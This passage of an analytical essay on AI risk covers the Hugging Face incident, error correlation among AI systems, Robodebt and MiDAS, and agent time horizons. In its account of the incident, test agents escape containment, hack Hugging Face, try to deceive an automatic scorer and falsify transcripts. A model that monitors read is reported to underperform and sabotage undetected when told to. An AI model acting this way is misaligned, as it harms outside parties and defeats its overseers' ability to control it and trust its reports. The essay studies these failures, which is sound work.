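### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, on hacking exercises. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. They found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

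The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They later broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems.

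The motive seems to have been a better score. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for answers online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answers but held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

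OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- On 26 May, or around then, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using internet access they weren't supposed to have.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the hacking exercises and decided that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, fixed what they had found and restarted the exercises two days later.

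Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the attack without knowing that it was the source. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that the agents had used, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that it was the source of the attack.

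OpenAI therefore took 12 days to understand what had happened after the agents first reached the internet, and the victim noticed first. Counting from the first sighting in May, it took eight weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models also hacked real systems during testing.

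The incident fits some of the premises better than others. The agents' skill at hacking clearly didn't give them the aim their makers intended, and a weaker model with the same aim would have failed. The more capable research model also did most of the damage. But its training had overlapped with the period when agents were getting away with similar behaviour, so the two models differed in what training had rewarded as well as in skill.

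The premise about freedom fits this case least well. OpenAI had tried to lock these agents in, and they got out. It hadn't relaxed its supervision out of trust. It had given them time, though, and agents that could work for longer were more likely to start probing their surroundings. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI found that the chance of such attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software that customers use.

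### Bad metrics and the threshold for danger

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in Social Europe that people have misread the incident, and that the trouble comes from training models to maximise narrow, imperfect metrics such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He compares today's models to a car with an impressive engine and faulty steering and brakes. He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models would escape human control.

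The evidence supports much of this argument. OpenAI's own investigation found that training had rewarded agents for out-of-bounds methods. Acemoglu also quotes the written reasoning of one agent, which acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That reads like the product of a scoring rule based on results, regardless of how the agent got them.

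Acemoglu's explanation conflicts with the argument less than it seems to, because a bad metric explains where a wrong aim comes from, and competence affects how much harm the aim can do. In the traffic simulation, the same bad rule was harmless with a small network and blocked a road with a larger one. The main disagreement is about remedies. Acemoglu wants simpler metrics and models confined to narrow fields, such as legal work, so that over-optimising one task doesn't distort behaviour elsewhere. He admits that he only suspects this distortion, because nobody can see inside the models well enough to be sure. The hacking exercises are an awkward case for him, because they were already a narrow task with a simple measure of success, and narrowing the task doesn't contain the harm when the task itself is breaking into computers.

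In a July 2026 column with Sarah O'Connor, summarised by Mint, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times answers people who doubt that AI is reliable enough to be dangerous. He argues that an AI system has to succeed close to 100% of the time across many messy tasks to replace workers, but may only need a reasonable chance, say one in two, of succeeding at the software tasks involved in hacking to be dangerous on a large scale.

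A system that succeeds half the time will complete ten tasks in a row only about 0.1% of the time, but if it needs just one success in ten attempts, it will get one 99.9% of the time. Even with a 1% chance per attempt, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. The attack on Hugging Face went roughly this way. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, but the rest were enough.

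This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences. But a failed attempt can set off an alarm, which is a strong reason to invest in alarms. The calculation also applies only where a single success is enough to do the damage. An AI system that sets a hospital's staff rota does harm through its ordinary errors, so reliability does protect people there. For break-ins, fraud and similar acts, a system can become dangerous well before a sensible firm would trust it with routine work.

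### Who decides how much freedom a system gets

The argument assumes that people give capable systems more freedom. That is partly a forecast about institutions, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is too pessimistic. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They see AI as a tool that people and organisations will mostly control, and they expect controlling it to become a growing part of people's work.

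Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a method and using it. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but a hospital or an insurer needs years to build a product around it, test it, satisfy regulators and retrain staff. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop, because safety limited how fast developers could expand testing. If the most dangerous jobs are the slowest to pass from people to AI, H rises slowly and people have time to correct mistakes.

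Regulation slows adoption, but one of their own examples shows that it doesn't guarantee the adopted systems are sound. Hospitals, which are heavily regulated, bought a tool from the software company Epic for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

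The Hugging Face incident also happened where the usual checks on AI use are weak. Slow adoption by hospitals did not protect Hugging Face, because AI companies are the first users of their own models, don't need a regulator's approval to run an internal test, and have agents working on machines connected to the outside world.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incident in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they think known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they don't think controlling AI agents is a solved problem, and they expect control to keep pace with capability only if companies invest enough in it. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies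 run themselves.

This brings them closer to their opponents than the 2025 essay suggested. Both sides now accept that capable agents can get out of weak containment. They differ on whether companies can be made to build strong containment in time, which depends more on law and money than on the nature of intelligence. Verma and Tkeshelashvili would shift effort from testing before release to supervision afterwards, with gradual roll-outs, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a system may keep running.

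### Methods that are hard to follow

For now, the most useful evidence for this kind of supervision is the model's written reasoning, which it produces before it acts. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the agents' reasoning was highly explicit about trying to deceive the automatic scorer. When OpenAI later ran its customer-facing review system on some of the transcripts, the system flagged many dangerous actions. This is the best objection to the premise that capable systems are hard to follow, because although the agents' methods were strange, a monitor reading their reasoning in July would have had plenty to flag.

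But the agents' records weren't fully trustworthy. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two groups may have counted different things.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of Astra, the model with the 0% score, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It still struggled to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require, and OpenAI found no sign of secret codes in the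 text. Because Astra was following instructions, these results measure its ability to do these things, not its tendency to do them.

Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of early Mythos Preview versions during the cover-ups and found patterns they associate with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. Such methods might one day make capable systems easier to follow than people are. But the researchers already knew which episodes to examine, and a monitor in daily use would have to find them among millions of ordinary ones.

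## Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

How hard an error is to find depends partly on whether it repeats. Suppose a company caps hotel bills at $180 a night and uses an AI system to handle expense claims. An auditor runs a $210 bill for one night through the system ten times. If the system approves $210 every time, it has a bias, meaning a consistent error. If it correctly approves $180 on six runs, approves $210 on two and rejects the claim on two, its errors come from variance, meaning that they differ from one attempt to the next.

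Running a claim twice is a decent test for variance, because the two answers will often disagree, but it can't detect bias, because the second answer will match the first. A system biased toward overpaying expensive hotel bills will also overpay all of them, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling out. However, a single correction can fix every case once somebody finds the bias.

### The Hot Mess study

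In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of error dominates as models improve and tasks get harder. They tested models from mid-2025, which are now old: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

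The study splits a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Its main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. A value of 0 means all the errors are consistent, and a value of 1 means none are.

The arithmetic is simplest for the software repairs. Each repair is run through a set of automatic tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model's repairs pass a test in a share m of the runs, the error is 1 − m, the squared bias is (1 − m)² and the variance is m(1 − m). For example, if the repairs pass in 3 runs out of 30, m is 0.1 and the error is 0.9, with 0.81 from bias and 0.09 from variance. The error-incoherence is only 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 because the model fails the test in nearly every run.

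The clearest finding was that, on every task, the longer a model spent reasoning or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although they were about as accurate. Length may still not be the cause, since some wrong answers may take a longer argument to reach. Separately, small slips can accumulate over a long task.

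Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent, and perhaps slightly less so, but that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

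With 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as statistical theory predicts, but bias did not change. An office can use averaging on a draft report, but not on payments that have already left the bank.

### Accidents and wrong aims

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, this weakens the argument that competence makes misalignment more dangerous, because a system whose aims change from one attempt to the next will struggle to carry out a long plan against its owners.

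The researchers make an exception for wrong goals that training rewards, and they think their results make reward hacking relatively more important. Their study could hardly have detected such goals, because its tasks had clear right answers and, in their judgement, targets without serious flaws. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of this kind, in which the agents' errors mostly pushed towards a better score. If the errors had scattered, the agents would have got in one another's way.

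The LessWrong user RobertM soon criticized the study in a post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM objects that error-incoherence is a share of the error, not an amount. A model that almost never errs could therefore score close to 1, and the score would not indicate how much damage it could do. RobertM also thinks the experiments on model size give some evidence against the claim that larger models are less coherent.

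Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior researchers, replied that he would still rather have such a model, because any unwanted goals would not be consistent across its copies or over time. He agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it. The revised post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues raised a more technical objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They found that the measure tends to rise as a model improves, even if the model changes its answers less often. The software arithmetic has the same problem. If repairs pass a test in 27 runs out of 30, the error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.9. That is nine times the error-incoherence of a model whose repairs pass in only 3 runs out of 30.

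The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions. If a model's most common answer is the right one, the measure counts practically all of its errors as variance. In an example Graham and colleagues made up, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1.000, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. They then applied four ordinary measures of consistency, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree, to the study's own data. On the hardest questions, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures.

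The apparent effect of size on hard questions is therefore probably an artefact of the measure. The finding on length is more reliable because the two halves compared had similar accuracy, but its evidence comes from models more than a year old.

Graham and colleagues also wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, and asked each model every question 20 times. Sixteen ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 incompatible positions per question. A model that researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but they may be poor stand-ins for a system that steadily pursues one wrong aim.

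In everyday use, the 1.06 means that current models nearly always give the same answer when asked a clear question again. This consistency is useful when the answer is right, but when it is wrong, asking again will probably produce the same wrong answer.

### What correlation does to a bad month

Bias on a single hotel bill costs $30. The bigger danger is that the same cause affects thousands of other bills. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ (rho), which measures how strongly errors in different decisions tend to occur together. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 the decisions are either all correct or all wrong.

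Suppose a system makes N decisions, each with a probability p of being wrong. Counting a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0, each decision has a variance of p(1 − p). Every pair of decisions adds a term for their tendency to err together, which is ρ × p(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) such terms because each pair counts twice. Adding everything up gives the variance of the total number of errors:

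Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The square root of this is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical month strays from the average. With 10,000 decisions a month and a 1% error rate, the average is 100 errors whatever the correlation:

| Correlation (ρ) | Average errors | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 | 10,000 |
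| 0.01 | 100 | about 100 | about 99 |
| 1 | 100 | about 995 | 1 |

If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, nearly every month has between 70 and 130 mistakes, which a manager can plan for. A correlation of just 0.01 between errors multiplies the standard deviation by ten because there are so many pairs of decisions. Under a standard model of correlated errors (the beta-binomial), about one month in 20 would then have more than 300 mistakes, which would practically never happen with independent errors. If the errors were perfectly correlated, there would be a 99% chance of a perfect month and a 1% chance that all 10,000 decisions are wrong.

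If every error causes the same loss, the loss formula gives the same expected loss in all three cases. A firm that tracks only its average error rate would see no difference between them until a bad month, which would probably take years to arrive when ρ = 1. This is one way tail risk can grow while the average improves.

The last column of the table is N divided by the expression in square brackets. With ρ = 0.01, that value never exceeds 100, however many decisions the system makes.

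### Voting and checking

Correlation also undermines the usual way of catching errors, which is to ask for another opinion. Suppose three checkers each get 1% of decisions wrong, and the majority wins. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same case:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If three checkers each get 1% of decisions wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. That is 3 errors in 10,000 decisions, where one checker would make 100. If the three always err on the same cases, the vote also makes 100 errors.

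Real AI checkers are somewhere in between, and some measurements put them closer to the bad end. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better and checked their verdicts against trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each 91% to 93% accurate. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

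As a rough illustration, suppose the three checkers with a 1% error rate copy one another on 56% of cases and vote independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.56. The majority would then make about 57 errors in 10,000 decisions, compared with 3 if the checkers were always independent and 100 for a single checker.

Using leading models from different companies didn't make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models made different mistakes. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strongest models on their own (93.3%), so a second opinion has to be accurate as well as independent.

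Other tests point the same way:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. They were worth 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, where independent voters of the same skill would almost never be wrong.
- Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model got 90.5% right and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.
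- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, a firm that uses one to check another would therefore have fewer errors to catch, but the checker would be more likely to share the errors that remain and miss them.

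### Hard questions and shared flaws

Some of this agreement may only reflect how hard certain questions are. Two students who studied separately can both fail the hardest questions in an exam without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two of the datasets behind these findings, including data from Kim and colleagues. When they allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

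But the only way to know how hard a question is for AI is to see how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions inside it look hard, and the method treats the shared errors as a result of difficulty. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI models, the models' errors seemed unrelated, and the shared errors appeared once they added models from other companies. They conclude that the amount of shared error depends on choices the analyst makes.

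Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using weaker models to estimate difficulty. The correlation among leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. In Kohli's test, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

The tests can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of those seven, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

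A vote among models fails when they share errors, whether those errors come from hard cases or shared training, though the cause matters when a firm chooses a remedy. Another company's model might fix a blind spot that comes from one company's training, but a case that is hard for every model needs a person or better information.

### When everyone uses the same system

The same reasoning applies to whole industries. Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many organisations that would otherwise decide separately use the same algorithm or very similar ones. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, they found that everyone can end up worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than anything each firm could use on its own.

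The standard example is two employers who hire from the same applicants, one after the other, each wanting the best person. If both use the same algorithm to rank applicants, the second employer gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second employer ranked the applicants itself, it would often get its own first choice, because the first employer would often have taken somebody else. Its ranking would be less accurate, but the benefit of a separate opinion can outweigh the loss of accuracy. Each employer may still prefer the more accurate algorithm when it decides alone, in which case neither switches.

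Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Random choice is a poor baseline, though, since some applicants don't fit the job and 20 careful recruiters would reject them too.

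Raghavan is now less worried about monoculture than many who cite his theory. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics have supposed, and doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss from monoculture in a model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Other theorists have found that applicants can benefit on average, partly because those who get several offers can choose among them.

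These replies are persuasive for hiring, where one firm's mistake mostly leaves the others unharmed and rejected applicants can try again. They are less reassuring for power or payments. Two hospitals losing their computers on the same night is worse than both wrongly rejecting the same nurse, because each hospital would normally send patients to the other. Failures can also spread from one organisation to the next, which is different from several organisations failing at the same time for the same reason.

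Organisations that use similar AI don't always become similar in ways that matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI coding assistants have made code style more uniform, while programmers' overall approaches to problems have stayed diverse. But in competitions that score entries on a public leaderboard and then on a private one, scores dropped more from the first to the second when the entries were more alike.

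Organisations can get some diversity among their models without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting answers about individual people. Ordinary training doesn't make use of this, so organisations would have to seek out models that differ.

### A simulated firm

*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), an essay submitted for a student prize run by Cambridge Judge Business School and McKinsey, applies the variance formula to a whole firm. It simulates 200 employees who increasingly defer to the same AI system, so when the system is wrong, many of them are wrong together. Their average errors fall by 38%, while the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. Productivity rises by 54%, which hides the problem from managers.

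These numbers come from a simulation, not from any real firm, and Hatmi calls it "a stress test, not a forecast". It assumes that in 8% of quarters the AI becomes less reliable just as business conditions turn bad, and the size of the worst losses depends heavily on that assumption. The AI's bad quarters would do less damage if they came at random. Still, the simulation shows that a falling average error rate doesn't prove that the worst case is improving.

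Hatmi estimates that spreading work across AI vendors would cut the worst losses by about 15%, and that requiring employees to form their own view before consulting the AI would cut them by more. The 15% estimate may be optimistic, because different companies' models make similar mistakes.

### Robodebt

Two government offices have shown what repeated errors do to people. Both applied fixed, human-written rules rather than modern AI, but their experience is a fair test of what happens when one system decides everyone's case the same way.

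Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It began as a pilot in 2015, expanded in 2016 and ran until November 2019. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only yearly income. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the two differed and the person didn't supply other evidence, the scheme used the average to calculate a debt.

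Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The scheme averages her $26,000 over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work, and to owe back most of her benefits.

The average is about right for people with a steady wage, but it was wrong in the same direction for everyone with irregular work. Running the calculation again would have produced the same debt, so the error was pure bias. Officials had used averaging before, but with more checking by staff. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

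In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Some may have owed money, but the averaging could not establish how much.

Complaints began almost at once, but the scheme survived them for several reasons. The government made recipients disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. When someone succeeded, staff corrected that person's debt but didn't change the rule. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled against the method in several cases in 2017. The tribunal didn't publish such decisions, and the department didn't appeal them to a more senior body whose decisions were public. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, and the case ended without a ruling on the method.

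Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the pilot, that averaging didn't fit the law. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman about that advice during the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of the scheme. The government didn't stop relying on averages until November 2019, shortly before it conceded another Federal Court case, brought by Deanna Amato.

### Michigan's fraud system

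In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what people had told the agency with what their employers had reported and treated differences as possible fraud. One of its rules made a smaller version of Robodebt's mistake by spreading a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so somebody who had worked one month and claimed benefits the next could appear to have done both at once.

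The second fault was worse. MiDAS sent the person a set of multiple-choice questions, and if no answer arrived within ten days, it could conclude that the person had committed fraud without any staff member reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, which it could collect from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made without human involvement were wrong, or about 34,000. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong, or about 10,000. Human involvement seems to have lowered the error rate considerably, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the rate was still very high.

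Fully automatic decisions continued for almost two years, until the summer of 2015. Many people couldn't complain because they didn't know they had been accused. The questions often went to online accounts that they had stopped using when their benefits ended, and some first heard of the accusation when the state seized a tax refund. By then the 30 days for an appeal had usually passed. The agency had cut about a third of its staff, so people who phoned struggled to reach anyone. Workers and a trade union filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015.

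Both agencies dealt with complaints one person at a time, which suits scattered errors such as a figure that a clerk has mistyped. When an error repeats, somebody has to group the complaints and look for a common cause. In Australia, a few dozen payslips would have been enough to reveal it. The cause would be harder to find with a language model. An investigator can read the instruction that divides a year's income by 26, but can seldom trace a model's mistakes to a readable line, so the pattern in the complaints may be the only clue.

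## How errors build up over long tasks and teams of agents

Robodebt repeated one mistake across hundreds of thousands of separate cases. An AI agent's mistake can also spread within a single job, because each step builds on the steps before it. If an agent preparing a company's accounts enters one invoice in the wrong currency, every later total that includes the invoice will be wrong.

Suppose each step is right with probability p, and the steps fail independently. The chance of finishing n steps without an error is:

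P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. For a 90% chance over 1,000 steps, it can make only about one error in every 9,500 steps.

### The half-life of an agent

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

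S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

S(t) is the chance that an agent completes a task that would take a skilled person time t, and h is the half-life, the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord was trying to explain data from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the experts took, that it completes half the time. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

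A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

If the half-life model is right, the 50% horizon is the half-life, and the horizon at any other success rate is a fixed fraction of it (32% of it for 80% success, for example). METR itself fits a more flexible curve, in which a second number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate p, as METR (2026) explains, is:

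horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The half-life model would put the 80% horizon at 4 hours 40 minutes. Extending both curves to higher success rates gives very different answers:

| Success rate | Half-life model | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes | 14 hours 30 minutes |
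| 80% | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 13 minutes | 9 seconds |

Nobody has measured the figures in the last two rows. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, so the figures for Opus 4.6 have changed. But the difference between 13 minutes and 9 seconds is too large for a small correction to matter. A company that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can't tell from this data how long a job it can safely hand over.

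The 50% figures are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

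METR has also run short of hard tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

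Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second.

A mix of easy and hard tasks also fits the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of its tasks, and a 20% chance on the other half. It completes 59.5% of one-hour tasks and 51% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first because most of the attempts that reach it are on easy tasks, although no individual task gets safer.

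In METR's data on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an "80% chance" of success may therefore succeed nearly every time on four-fifths of its tasks and fail every time on the others.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's usual curve can't separate the two explanations, but repeated attempts at the same task can help. If an agent has a constant hazard, succeeding in four out of four attempts is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long, so the horizon for four out of four should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so the outcomes of attempts at the same task agree more than a constant hazard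 allows.

That is evidence against a hazard that falls as a task goes on. Either the risk rises towards the end of a task, or the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard the task is for an AI. Zhao's results for the newer version of METR's tests depend on how METR estimated the human times, so the question remains open. Settling it would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

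The answer matters because a second attempt can fix a random slip but won't help with a kind of task the agent always fails, as with the biased expense system.

### Success on real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents succeed at real internal research tasks. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

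These figures put the 50% horizon for this work at roughly two to four hours or a little less, far below the benchmark figure for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

They also allow a rough test of the half-life model. Tasks in the longer group take about twice as long, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. As with METR's tasks, the longer tasks that agents can do are probably ones that suit them.

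According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, data from inside OpenAI and Google show that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening. Some of the gap comes from extrapolating beyond what METR has measured, but the messiness of real work surely explains part of it, since agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's tests.

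### Measuring reliability directly

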